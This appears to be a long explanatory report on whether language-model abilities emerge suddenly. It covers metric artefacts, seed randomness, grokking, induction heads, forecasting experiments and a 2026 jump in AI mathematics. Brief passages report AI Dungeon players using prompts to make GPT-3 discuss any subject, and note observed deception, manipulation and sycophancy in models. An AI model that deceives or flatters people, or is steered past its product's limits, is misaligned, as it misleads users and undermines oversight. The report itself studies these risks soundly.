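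Schaeffer and colleagues connect this to scaling laws by supposing that the loss per token falls as a power of the number of parameters, N. A model then gets all L tokens of an answer right with probability

exp(−L × (N/c)^α),

where c is a constant and α is a negative number. This formula also shows why the rise is not a phase transition in the strict sense. For the score to go from 10 to 90 per cent, the loss per token has to fall by a factor of about 22, however long the answer is. Longer answers therefore shift the rise towards larger models, but the model still has to grow by the same factor to get through it. A true transition would become sharper as something grew towards infinity, and here making L larger does not have that effect.

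To test their explanation, they gave four GPT models two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition problems. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, performance improved smoothly with model size. With more test questions, they found that even the smallest model did better than chance. The share of fully correct answers also fell as answers got longer, roughly as the formula predicts.

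Schaeffer and colleagues then turned to BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests by many researchers. Over 92 per cent of the emergent abilities reported on it appeared under one of two scores. One is exact match, as in the sums above. The other gives a model 1 if it assigns the highest probability to the right option in a multiple-choice question and 0 otherwise. With two options, a model that raises its probability for the right one from 0.49 to 0.51 goes from a score of 0 to 1, while its squared error falls only from 0.26 to 0.24. When they rescored LaMDA's answers with a measure based on squared error, the emergent abilities they had picked out disappeared. They could rescore only models whose outputs were public, so the 92 per cent figure is not an estimate of how many reported abilities would disappear under a smoother measure.

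Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They warned that scoring by exact match can make a series of small improvements look like a jump, and on six BIG-Bench tasks they found that the loss fell as small models grew, even while their scores stayed flat. They considered this explanation incomplete, partly because it could not be used to predict the model size at which scores would rise.

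The addition figures show why smooth improvement can still be hard to predict. If the score is the probability of a correct answer, the loss on the whole answer is the negative natural logarithm of the score. This loss was about 2.5 for the GPT-3 model with 13 billion parameters and 0.22 for the one with 175 billion, so it fell by a factor of about 11 as the model grew by a factor of about 13. For ordinary text, a scaling law that OpenAI researchers published in 2020 implies a fall of only about 18 per cent over the same range. Improvement at addition may have been smooth, but nobody could have predicted its pace from the overall loss. OpenAI also trained no GPT-3 model between these two sizes, so the figures cannot show whether the score jumped or rose steadily.

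According to Stanford's AI institute, HAI, Schaeffer thought people could perhaps stop worrying about unpredictable emergent abilities. The paper is more cautious and says it does not rule out emergent abilities in language models. Alex Tamkin, a researcher at Anthropic, told Quanta Magazine (2024) that some jumps remain even when a task has only one step or the measure is continuous. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) gives examples in which MMLU performance starts to improve at a particular pretraining loss, even on continuous measures.

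Some thresholds do not depend on scoring. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval puzzle that a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, cannot solve unless it has a minimum number of layers. This is a good counterexample to the view that every jump is an illusion, but the puzzle is artificial, and few of the abilities on Wei and colleagues' list have a known minimum of this kind. Researchers had not settled the matter by October 2026, when the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still described the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

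### When only complete success counts

Even when a smoother measure removes a jump, the strict score may be the one that matters for safety. A hacker gains little from an attack if only nine of its ten steps work. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best measure may depend on what people care about.

The effect is stronger for longer tasks. If a task has a hundred steps and any error ruins it, an AI that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time succeeds in about 0.6 per cent of attempts. At 99 per cent per step it succeeds in 37 per cent of attempts, and at 99.9 per cent in 90 per cent. An evaluator who measures only individual steps might consider the last improvement minor, although it turns an AI that usually fails into one that usually succeeds.

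However, a developer who measures the success rate per step can calculate the success rate for the whole task, so a steep rise of this kind need not be a surprise. The calculation is accurate only if errors are independent and any single error makes the task fail. An AI that notices and repairs its mistakes will succeed sooner than the formula predicts, while one that tends to misunderstand the task at the start may fail far more often, even if it carries out each later step well.

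Repeated attempts also make success more likely. An AI that completes a task 11 per cent of the time has about a 69 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. If a criminal can check the results and try again, the AI may therefore be dangerous well before it scores highly on single attempts. Other harms require only a low success rate. A fraudster who sends a million messages can make money even if nearly all of them fail, and the damage grows roughly in proportion to the success rate.

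### The same ability at different times, or never

Most graphs of emergent abilities show one training run for each model size. But two models with the same design and training data can turn out differently, because a number called the seed determines the parameters' random starting values and the shuffled order of the text.

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied this using Pythia, a family of openly available models whose developers saved copies at many points during training. They used five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each. In one task, a model had to continue a sequence that had already appeared in its prompt. They counted the ability as present once the model gave the right token a higher probability than any other.

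All ten models with 160 million parameters learned to do this, as did all ten with 410 million. Among the smaller models, some learned it and others never did, although only the random seed was different. The models that learned it did so at widely varying points in training, and larger models learned it earlier on average.

Strict scoring cannot explain these jumps, because Baherwani and colleagues also tracked a continuous measure, the probability of the right token. It stayed very low and then rose sharply between one saved copy of the model and the next. For most of training, these copies are 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000 steps. The change may be gradual on a finer scale, but a developer who tested the model every few thousand steps would see the ability appear all at once.

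The researchers traced the change to the model's attention heads, the components that control which earlier tokens the model draws on. Before the jump, the relevant heads spread their attention almost evenly. Afterwards, some attended to the previous token and others to the item to copy, and the model needed both kinds. They then took the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the first copy of the model that had the ability and imposed them on the copy just before it. This recovered most of the improvement, so the earlier copy already had nearly everything else it needed.

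Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using 200 random seeds for each model size, and then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models split into one group that could add the longer numbers and one that could not, with few in between. The share of successful models rose gradually with size, but the most common result jumped when the successful group became the larger one. The two groups remained distinct when the researchers measured loss instead of correct answers.

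Zhao and colleagues did find that models need some minimum size to succeed. When they varied the number of layers, a group of successful models first appeared at three layers. But most models of that size still failed, and the most common result jumped only at a larger size. So the smallest model that can learn a skill may be much smaller than the one in which researchers first notice it.

They found a similar split in models that people use. They randomised the last part of Qwen2.5, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and retrained it on a mixture of news and exam questions, repeating this 80 times. When exam questions made up a tenth of the mixture, the version with 0.5 billion parameters learned to give valid multiple-choice answers in some runs and scored close to zero in others, while the version with 1.5 billion parameters always learned. The experiment mainly tests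 whether a model picks up the format of the exam, so it is weaker evidence about how models acquire knowledge.

These results strongly undermine the idea that an ability has one critical size. Suppose that five models of increasing size have a 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 per cent chance of learning some skill. If many developers each train one model of each size, about 10 per cent of them will first see the skill in the smallest model, 27 per cent in the second, 32 per cent in the third, 22 per cent in the fourth and 9 per cent in the largest. About 1 per cent won't see it in any model. Developers could therefore plot sudden jumps at different sizes and report different critical sizes, even though the chance of learning the skill rises steadily.

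The scale at which an ability appears also depends on how developers train the model, and Wei and colleagues themselves said it is not a fixed property of the ability. The PaLM model with 62 billion parameters did better than chance on 14 BIG-Bench tasks where the larger LaMDA and GPT-3 models had not, perhaps because it had better training data. Google researchers first found that training a model to follow instructions helped only at about 68 billion parameters, but others soon got similar results with 11 billion. After OpenAI trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters on human feedback, people preferred its answers to those of much larger models.

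For a safety team, this means a harmless result from one model is weaker evidence about another model of the same size than it appears. But the gradual rise in the chance of success could help with forecasting. If three out of a hundred small models learn a skill, that is an early sign that larger ones may learn it reliably. A developer who trained only one small model would probably miss that sign. Zhao and colleagues therefore recommend forecasting both the chance that a run succeeds and how well successful runs perform.

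It is unclear how far this applies to the largest models. The Pythia models in the study all had fewer than a billion parameters, and the skills were elementary. At 160 million parameters, chance still affected when a model learned the copying task, but no longer whether it did. Larger models may learn harder skills only on some training runs, but developers are unlikely to find out by repeating a run, because training a leading model even twice is so expensive.

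### What the word explains

Yudkowsky objected to the word "emergence" long before anyone applied it to language models. In his 2007 essay "The Futility of Emergence", he noted that people usually define emergent phenomena as arising from the interaction of many simpler parts. This is true of almost everything larger than a quark, so calling something emergent says very little about it. His test was to delete the word and see whether anything was lost. Saying that intelligence is an emergent product of neurons adds nothing to saying that it is a product of neurons. Yudkowsky compared the word to "magic", because it can make people feel they have explained something when they can't predict anything new about it.

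Wei and colleagues' definition improves on this by separating abilities that small models lack from those they have, but it still only describes a pattern. Saying that addition emerged in GPT-3 adds no information to the scores of 8 and 80 per cent. The formula p¹⁰ is an explanation in Yudkowsky's sense, because it predicts that longer sums will become reliable later. The account based on attention heads is also one, because it predicts that copying a few patterns into an earlier version of the model will give it the ability. Wei and colleagues acknowledged that there were few compelling explanations for the abilities they had collected.

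Krakauer and colleagues want to keep the word "emergent", but not for improvements that are merely abrupt or surprising. A computer program may do nothing useful until somebody adds the last line, but that does not make its abilities emergent. They also distinguish between systems whose simple parts, such as water molecules, produce complex behaviour and systems that take in complexity from outside. Language models belong to the second group, because training adjusts every parameter to fit an enormous amount of human writing, so a new ability may simply reflect what was in the text.

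They would accept evidence that a model had reorganised internally in a way that allows a simpler description of its behaviour. The Pythia experiments provide some evidence of this, since a few attention patterns account for most of the change, but so far only for elementary skills. For safety, the definition of emergence matters mainly when people treat the word as evidence that more surprises must follow. An AI that suddenly becomes able to design a weapon is equally dangerous whether or not its new ability counts as emergent.

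McKenzie seems to find physics more useful, writing that the comparison between language models and phase transitions is "more than just a physics metaphor" and crediting Wei and colleagues with making it rigorous. This credit is generous, because Wei and colleagues identified no order parameter and did not show that anything becomes sharper as models grow. McKenzie also raises much the same difficulties, noting that researchers have not agreed on a measure that shows clear discontinuities and that true discontinuities exist only in infinite systems. In physics, finding the right order parameter has often taken great insight and sometimes earned a Nobel Prize, so the lack of one in a field this young does not show that none exists.

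McKenzie therefore disagrees with Krakauer and colleagues less than their conclusions suggest, because an emergent ability could develop gradually under either definition. McKenzie is also not surprised that nobody can predict what larger language models will do, since physicists have rarely predicted new states of matter.

### Harmful abilities

The abilities that made emergence famous were mostly harmless, such as arithmetic and unscrambling words. Ganguli and colleagues called their examples "relatively anodyne" and said only that harmful abilities might appear in the same way. Neither they nor Wei and colleagues reported a seriously dangerous ability that was absent from smaller models and appeared abruptly in a larger one.

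Wei and colleagues discussed risks that change with scale. Larger GPT-3 models were more likely to repeat common human falsehoods, and larger models in general were more likely to memorise parts of their training data. Wei and colleagues argued that such risks matter whether or not they fit the definition of emergence, and mentioned inadvertent deception and the production of harmful content as risks that might appear only in future models. McKenzie lists deception, manipulation and sycophancy among the behaviours that researchers have since observed. These observations confirm the concern about undesirable behaviour, but they do not show that it appeared suddenly or that nobody could have predicted it.

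The harmless cases are still relevant because the explanations don't depend on whether an ability is harmful. A cyberattack, like a long sum, can have many steps that all need to work, and a model might lack a single attention pattern that it needs for either. It is therefore reasonable to expect steep rises in scores on some tests of dangerous abilities. There is less reason to expect these rises to come without warning. Better measurements revealed earlier progress on many of the tasks that had seemed to show a jump, and the chance of learning a skill can rise gradually even when individual training runs show a jump. However, researchers mostly found these signs after they knew which ability to look for.

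An ability can also surprise developers without any jump, because nobody thought to test for it. Ganguli and colleagues give the example of AI Dungeon, a fantasy game whose developers had adapted GPT-3 for role-playing. Players found prompts that made it discuss any subject, which gave them access to nearly everything GPT-3 could do. The researchers also had language models predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend, a use they oppose, to illustrate how a harmful ability can develop in a model that nobody built for it.

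## Sudden learning in small networks and attempts to forecast it

Small networks are the best place to check whether warning signs precede a sudden gain in ability, because researchers can train them hundreds of times, save copies during training and examine their inner workings afterwards. The two laboratory examples that researchers most often call phase changes are grokking, in which a network that has memorised its training examples suddenly begins to get new ones right, and the formation of induction heads, which let a language model continue a pattern from earlier in its text.

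### Grokking and induction heads

*Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) first reported the delayed jump in accuracy in small networks trained on artificial puzzles. The standard puzzle is modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock, so 9 + 5 = 2 with a modulus of 12. The researchers train a network on some of the possible sums and test it on the rest. The network soon gets every training sum right while doing no better than chance on the others. If training continues long enough, its accuracy on the unseen sums rises sharply to nearly 100 per cent. This takes longer when the network has fewer training examples.

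*Omnigrok* (2022) reproduced grokking outside arithmetic, with handwritten digits, film reviews and molecules. It used a slightly unusual training set-up and found that the jump was usually less dramatic than in arithmetic.

Induction heads appear in ordinary language models. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", they make "sat" more likely, because "sat" followed "cat" earlier. As in the Pythia models' copying task, two kinds of attention head work together. A previous-token head records at each position which token came before it. The induction head, in a later layer, attends to the position that follows "cat" and copies the token there, "sat".

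Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 models through training. They measured how much better each model predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th, since a model that learns from what it has just read should predict better later in the text. Most of this improvement appeared between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, at the same time as the induction heads and a small bump in the training loss. This happened in models of every size with more than one layer. When the researchers changed the design so that induction heads formed at a different time, the timing of the improvement changed to match. The paper also reports that no scheduled change in the training settings coincided with the jump, and that the jump developed in the same way on a different dataset.

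The evidence that induction heads cause most of this improvement is only correlational for large models, but it is stronger for small ones. *What needs to go right for an induction head* (2024) describes a small transformer whose loss suddenly fell to almost zero as its induction heads formed. Removing the direct contribution of its first-layer heads then lowered its accuracy only from 99.99 to 99.98 per cent, so its correct predictions came directly from the induction heads in the second layer.

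Olsson and colleagues thought the episode might matter for safety because dangerous behaviour could also appear abruptly. But this episode spanned 2.5 billion tokens of training, so a developer who saved a copy of the model every 100 million tokens would have about 25 copies from that period.

### Hidden progress behind the jump

In 2023 researchers found out what a network does while it seems to be stuck. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out the complete algorithm that a small transformer learns for modular addition. It turns numbers into rotations. With a modulus of p, the number a becomes a turn through the angle ωa, where ω = 2πk/p for some whole number k. Turning by a and then by b gives the angle for a + b, and a full circle leads back to the start, which takes care of the clock arithmetic. The network then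 gives every possible answer c a score of

cos(ω(a + b − c)),

which reaches its maximum of 1 at the right answer. With p = 113 and k = 1, the neighbouring answers still score 0.998. The network therefore adds up the scores for several values of k, which makes the right answer stand out.

Nanda and colleagues divide training into three phases. In the first, the network memorises its examples. In the second, it gradually builds the rotation algorithm, although its answers to new sums remain poor. In the third, it removes what it had memorised. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which extends this work to other mathematical operations, explains that the jump in accuracy on new problems comes in the last phase, when the memorised answers stop interfering with the general algorithm.

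Nanda and colleagues measured the hidden progress by removing everything except the rotations and testing what was left. This measure improved smoothly before the jump in accuracy, much as the average cluster in a random network grows before the giant one appears. But they could build the measure only after analyzing a fully trained network, so they could use it to anticipate the jump in the next network trained on modular addition, but not in the first one.

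### A critical dataset size

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, went further and predicted effects that nobody had reported. Their theory starts from weight decay, a common training method that penalises large parameters. Training then minimises

prediction error + (α/2) × (sum of the squared parameters),

where α sets the strength of the penalty. If two mechanisms inside the network both fit the training examples, weight decay favours the one that gives equally confident answers with smaller parameters.

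A memorising mechanism needs larger parameters for every example added, while a general rule already covers new examples and needs no increase. Suppose, for illustration, that memorising takes one unit of parameter size per example and the rule takes 3,000 units in total. Above 3,000 examples, the critical dataset size, the rule needs smaller parameters than memorising does. Grokking happens above this size, and generalisation is delayed because the network learns the rule more slowly than it memorises. In a simple simulation, Varma and colleagues got grokking when the rule needed smaller parameters than memorising and was slower to learn. When they made the rule need larger parameters than memorising, the network never generalised, and when they made the two equally quick to learn, the delay disappeared.

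The theory implies that grokking should be reversible. A network that has grokked should go back to memorising if training continues on a dataset well below the critical size, even if that dataset contains no new examples. Varma and colleagues called this "ungrokking" and then observed it. Near the critical size, the theory allowed either an all-or-nothing result or a lasting mixture of the two mechanisms. They found a mixture in a network whose accuracy made a delayed jump to only 83 per cent. They also predicted that the strength of weight decay would not move the threshold, because it penalises both mechanisms alike.

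This theory is the closest counterpart in grokking research to the derivation of the giant cluster. It has a control parameter, the number of examples, and an order parameter, the accuracy on new ones. But it predicts only that a threshold exists and what happens on either side, so researchers still have to measure where the threshold is. The threshold also depends on the size of the network. In *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (2024), a network with a 64-unit hidden layer needed about 3,000 examples, and one with a 32-unit layer needed about 4,000.

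### Waiting for noise

Another possible explanation of the delay is that the network is stuck in a metastable state, like supercooled water, until random noise knocks it out. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (Ersoy and Wiesner, June 2026) tested this on a three-layer network with only 170 parameters. The network was linear, meaning its outputs were weighted sums of its inputs, so its possible states could be calculated.

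The network had two patterns to learn. Let λ be the strength with which it has learned one of them and s the correct strength. Its error on that pattern is ½(λ − s)², and weight decay adds a penalty proportional to λ^(2/3). At first, the penalty grows faster than the error falls, since λ^(2/3) is already 0.01 when λ is only 0.001. Learning a little of the pattern therefore gives a higher total loss than learning none of it, much as a small ball of ice tends to melt. The network has to cross this barrier before further learning lowers the total loss.

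The noise comes from the way training works. Each update uses a small random batch of examples, so it points only roughly in the right direction. The noise gets stronger with a higher learning rate, r, which sets the size of each step, and weaker with a larger batch size, B. A formula that chemists have long used for reaction rates then gives the average wait as

τ = τ₀ exp(cB/r),

where c depends on the barrier and τ₀ sets the timescale. The logarithm of the wait grows in proportion to B/r. If somebody doubles the batch size and the exponent goes from 5 to 10, the wait grows by a factor of e⁵, or about 150. A network that used to escape after 1,000 steps on average would then need about 150,000.

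Ersoy and Wiesner deliberately trapped networks by starting them from copies trained under stronger weight decay. Networks with random starting values learned both patterns in about 10 passes through the data. Those trapped with one pattern took about 5,500 passes, and those trapped with neither took more than 10,000. Across five learning rates, with 50 runs at each, the logarithm of the average wait fell almost exactly on the predicted straight line (R² = 0.991). They kept the batch size fixed, so the experiment tested only the learning-rate part of the ratio.

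The slope of that line implies a barrier about fifty times higher than the one they calculated directly. They attribute the difference to the network's many other parameters. But in their formula, the correction for those parameters multiplies all the waits by the same factor and leaves the slope unchanged, so the discrepancy needs another explanation.

It is also doubtful that ordinary grokking works this way. In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) removed batch noise by using every training example in every update, and their networks still grokked. The steady progress that Nanda and colleagues found also counts against this explanation, because supercooled water makes no progress towards freezing while it stays liquid. Ersoy and Wiesner acknowledge that "grokking" may cover several mechanisms.

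Where noise-driven escape occurs, the transition is real but its timing is known only on average. If the chance of escape is the same at every step, about one run in ten will escape within 11 per cent of the average wait, and about one in ten will take more than 2.3 times the average. Measuring the average more precisely does not narrow this spread.

Truong and colleagues also show that an apparent critical point can result from how long grokking takes. When their networks trained freely, they grokked when the overall size of their parameters had shrunk to a particular value, which varied by only 1 to 2 per cent between training sets of different sizes. But the networks also grokked when the researchers held the parameters at other sizes, although holding them 10 per cent larger roughly doubled the wait. The apparent critical value was the size the shrinking parameters had reached by the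 time the network usually grokked.

### Warning signals

Several groups have looked for signals that rise before grokking without anyone having to understand the finished algorithm. Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, a February paper, takes two batches of training examples and updates a copy of the network on the first and then the second. Another copy gets the same batches in the opposite order. If the loss were a flat slope, both copies would end up in the same place. The distance between them indicates how strongly the loss surface curves. (Critical slowing down, by contrast, comes from a valley that gets flatter.)

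Xu tried this on two tasks, translating commands such as "jump twice" into actions and tracking how deeply brackets are nested. The signal rose before grokking in 26 of the 27 runs that grokked, and never appeared in the other. The lead ranged from 200 to 112,000 steps, compared with 600 to 1,600 in earlier experiments on modular arithmetic. Amplifying the effect sped up grokking on both tasks, while suppressing it delayed or prevented grokking, so the signal is probably related to the cause.

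The alarm is much weaker as a forecast. In three bracket runs differing only in random seed, it went off at step 200 each time, but the networks grokked at steps 2,900, 4,400 and 7,500. Xu fits a close mathematical relation between the lead and the time of grokking, but someone still waiting for a network to grok doesn't know that time. The evidence on false alarms is also thin. Xu reports no false positives because none of six control networks grokked, but that doesn't show whether the alarm went off in any of them. In the earlier arithmetic experiments, curvature grew 30- to 50-fold in networks that never grokked, and the alarm requires only a tenfold rise and a minimum level.

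In *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) forecast when a network will grok. They measure how evenly the network's internal activity is spread across directions, and extrapolate from the decline in evenness. The forecasts came 12,370 steps ahead on average, with a 95 per cent range of 6,000 steps either way. But the same decline also happened in a simpler type of network that never grokked, so the decline alone does not show that a jump is coming.

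### Forecasts scored in advance

The most careful test so far is *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, July 2026). Howe wrote down the forecasting rules before running the experiments, then scored them on whether they gave useful notice, whether the event fell inside the predicted interval, and how often they raised false alarms.

The main experiment used small two-layer transformers and an artificial language with repeated passages. Thirty of these networks differed only in their random seed. Fifteen more could not develop induction heads, either because their text contained no repetition or because they had only one layer. Howe's alarm went off when a previous-token head formed, since the induction head depends on it.

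The thirty models learned to copy at between 5,650 and 7,400 steps. The alarm came a median of 975 steps earlier, and its timing predicted almost perfectly the order in which the models would learn (a correlation of 0.977). A rule based on training loss predicted the order equally well, but only 50 steps ahead. Howe then predicted a 300-step window for each model, and all fifteen models held back for testing learned to copy within their windows. Always guessing the middle of the observed range could have produced errors of up to 875 steps, so the forecasts were an improvement, though over a fairly narrow range.

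Howe then applied the rule to new models without changing it. It was right for all 10 wider models trained on text with less repetition, and for 9 out of 10 trained on a different artificial language. Neither test produced any false alarms.

Howe then tried to make the rule fail using a new "trap" language. Knowing the previous token was useful in itself in this language, so training favoured previous-token heads even in models that could not learn to copy. The rule gave a false alarm in all ten of these blocked models. A second rule, also written down beforehand, required both the previous-token head and the first faint signs of copying to be present at once. It gave no false alarms in the same ten models, and a median of 1,900 steps' notice in the models that did learn. It also gave no false alarms across all 33 blocked models in the study, though this is still compatible with a true false-alarm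 rate of up to about 9 per cent.

The fixed delay of 975 steps did not hold either. Halving the learning rate or the batch size more than doubled the gap between alarm and event. The ratio between the two steps stayed roughly constant, with the ability appearing at about 1.19 times the step at which the alarm went off. Howe found this ratio by looking back over 80 runs, then tested it on five new ones, all of which fell within the predicted range. Nobody knows why the ratio takes this value.

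These results are good evidence that the sudden appearance of an ability can be predicted in an individual run. However, they come from one researcher, one ability and very small models, and Howe recorded the predictions in a public code repository rather than with an independent registry. Howe's work on grokking was less successful. On arithmetic tasks, no method could keep false alarms to 5 per cent, because blocked networks showed more apparent progress than successful networks did before their jump. Another signal seemed to give 34,200 steps' notice but failed its confirmation test. Neither Xu's signal nor the entropy forecast has passed a test of this kind.

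### Does the change sharpen with size?

Strictly, a change is a phase transition only if it becomes sharper as the system grows, as it does in the random network. Forecasting these changes does not depend on whether they meet that definition.

Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, claim to have found a transition in a model with 3.6 million parameters. They trained it on Shakespeare one character at a time and examined the words it produced. Around epochs 230 to 250 (an epoch is normally one pass through the text), the statistics of correctly spelled words changed abruptly, while the loss curve stayed smooth. The average length of correct words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 letters. The pattern held across five random seeds.

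The experiment shows that the model went fairly quickly from fragments to words. It cannot show a phase transition in the strict sense, because it used only one size of model and so could not test whether the change sharpens with model size. Even in this model the change was not especially sharp, since the growth in correct vocabulary that Hong and Hong count as part of the transition lasted from epoch 250 to 400. They argue that their measures avoid the scoring problem that Schaeffer and colleagues identified. But they first sort words into correct and incorrect, and "you" counts as correct only if all three letters are right. A steady improvement in accuracy on individual letters could therefore produce some of the steepness.

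Some of the 2026 papers on grokking vary network size. *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks* (Wang, 2026) reports experiments on networks of eight sizes, from 81 to 2,001 parameters. At each stage of training, Wang simulated cascades in which large parameter updates set off further updates. The largest cascade grew with the number of parameters N as N^D, and the exponent D rose continuously from about 0.90 before the network suddenly learned its task to 1.20 afterwards. Doubling the size of the network therefore made the largest cascade 1.9 times as big before the sudden learning and 2.3 times as big after it. The task had only four examples and no separate test set, so this was not grokking in the usual sense.

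A follow-up, *Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers* (Wang, 2026), used modular addition and six transformers with 6,635 to 115,003 parameters. This time D fell from 1.12 to 0.92, while in networks that did not grok it stayed above 1. Wang interprets the opposite changes in D across the two papers as movement towards a shared critical state at D = 1. It is equally natural to conclude that the two tasks have no common signature. Both papers measure how cascades scale with size, but not how the steepness of the jump does.

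In their study of parameter size, Truong and colleagues varied the task instead, trying five moduli. Their formula for the delay held with nearly the same exponent for the four they could use. This makes the formula more credible, but again it describes how long the delay lasts, not how sharply the network changes.

*Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* provides the most direct evidence on sharpness, and it suggests that the transition does not sharpen as networks get wider. Networks partially succeed in a band of dataset sizes between those at which they only memorise and those at which they fully generalise. This band was about 1,000 examples wide for every network tested. Because wider networks have a lower critical dataset size, the band grew relative to that size, from about a quarter of it at a width of 32 to about a third at a width of 64. The results are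 averages over 11 random seeds, so what looks like partial success could also be a mixture of complete successes and complete failures.

A proper test of whether sudden learning is a phase transition would train networks of many sizes and measure the range of dataset sizes over which accuracy rises from 10 to 90 per cent. It would then check whether that range shrinks steadily, relative to the critical dataset size, as the networks get larger. Training steps are a poor control parameter because they act more like time than like temperature. A rapid rise in accuracy during training does not show that the transition is sharp, just as water freezing quickly does not show that its freezing point is sharp.

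### From induction heads to dangerous abilities

Howe could forecast induction because it is a named ability with an exact test, researchers already knew which component comes first, and one graphics card could run the training over a hundred times. A developer who wanted to forecast a dangerous ability in a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) would need some equivalent of all three.

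Naming the ability can be difficult because a task like breaking into a computer network takes many skills, which may appear at different times, whereas copying a repeated sequence takes only one. The developer would have to choose a test and a passing score before training began.

Identifying the precursor is a bigger obstacle. Researchers know the precursor of induction heads because they had worked out how induction heads function, and Howe accepts that nobody has done this for most abilities of concern. The trap language also shows that knowing a component the ability needs is not enough. Many components in a large model probably serve several purposes, so one that a dangerous ability needs may form for harmless reasons. A developer would have to combine signals, as Howe did, and test the combination on models that cannot acquire the ability, perhaps because their training data lacked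 the relevant material.

Developers cannot repeat training runs at the largest scale. They could calibrate a forecast on many small models, but only if small models can learn the ability, and the forecast would also have to hold for the large model. Under Howe's final rule, the ability appears 1.11 to 1.36 times as far into training as the alarm. If this held for a frontier model whose precursor formed after 10 trillion tokens, the ability would appear between 11.1 and 13.6 trillion tokens, which leaves time to act.

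There is little evidence so far that it would hold. Howe examined seven sets of saved copies from three families of public language models, and the previous-token head came before induction in all of them. But the copies are too far apart in training to check the ratio. In OLMo-2, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, the previous-token head was present at 1 billion tokens, and induction had appeared by the next copy examined, at 21 billion.

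Some abilities might also appear through noise-driven escape, without any precursor. Developers could then estimate the probability that such an ability appears during a run of a given length by training smaller models repeatedly. They could plan around that probability, as engineers do for a part with a known failure rate, but they would not know when the ability would appear.

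## The 2026 jump in mathematics and OpenAI's loss thresholds

Howe could forecast induction because it is a single, well-understood ability. In 2026 AI systems made a far larger jump, this time in research mathematics, and most forecasters badly underestimated it. OpenAI's chief scientist has since proposed tracking pretraining loss to judge when the next jump is near, though he does not know which abilities it will bring.

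### A wave of solved problems

In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), djbinder recalls that a few years earlier people mocked language models because they could not reliably multiply numbers. In mid-2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859.

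To measure the change, djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were solved in the six months before December 2026, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. Four were solved in the best single year of that period, so the recent pace was 16 times as fast.

The largest batch of results came on 6 October, when OpenAI published solutions or partial results for 372 problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, note that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems. About 63 per cent of the 372 results were full solutions, so the model completely solved roughly 6 per cent of the problems it tried. Each result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing and cost very roughly $100 to $1,000. OpenAI withdrew three proofs and repaired 14 others.

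Only 21 per cent of the October results were counterexamples, even though a computer can search through many candidates to find one. In djbinder's top 300 problems, counterexamples made up about a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

Mathematicians were astonished. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Tim Santens describes one of the October theorems as something he had thought was "complete science fiction". Roman Sauer recognised one of his own favourite tricks in the model's work on two problems that he considered as far apart as problems could be.

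The count of solved problems probably exaggerates how suddenly AI's mathematical ability improved. An open problem is one that mathematicians have failed to solve, so a steadily improving system scores zero until it can solve something they could not. Suppose 100 open problems have difficulties spread evenly between 10 and 12 on some scale, and a system's ability starts at zero and rises by one point a year. The system solves nothing for ten years and then solves all 100 in the next two, even though its ability grows at a constant rate. The Olympiad results show that AI was improving at mathematics before it began to solve famous problems.

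Forecasters underestimated the pace even on a test where progress was visible. FrontierMath is a collection of very hard problems whose answers a program can check. Benjamin Todd, who was more bullish about AI than most, had predicted a best score of 32 per cent by the end of 2026, but models reached 94 per cent by September. In October he published *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, which scored 18 months of AI forecasts, including ones about revenue. The public and superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction, underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but still expected too little, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

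Company leaders see internal results before anyone else, so their better record fits the pattern of Fermi's pile, which surprised mainly people without access to the measurements. But they also have a commercial reason to be optimistic, and that bias would have improved their scores in a period of fast progress.

### The idea of a loss threshold

Researchers had proposed a link between loss and abilities before the 2026 results. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same data and tested copies saved during training. Copies with the same loss got similar scores, whatever their size. On MMLU and some other tests, they did no better than chance until the loss had fallen to about 2.2.

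Du and colleagues therefore redefined an emergent ability as one that is absent in models with higher loss and present in models with lower loss. This partly answers Krakauer and colleagues' objection that "scale" lumps several things together. A small model trained for a long time and a large one trained briefly can reach the same loss, and on this view they should then have similar abilities.

Work in 2025 on in-context recall, in which a model retrieves something from earlier in its input, found a similar pattern, with models of different sizes changing at about the same loss. On 74 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-Bench, loss predicts how well a model learns from examples in its prompt, regardless of the model's size.

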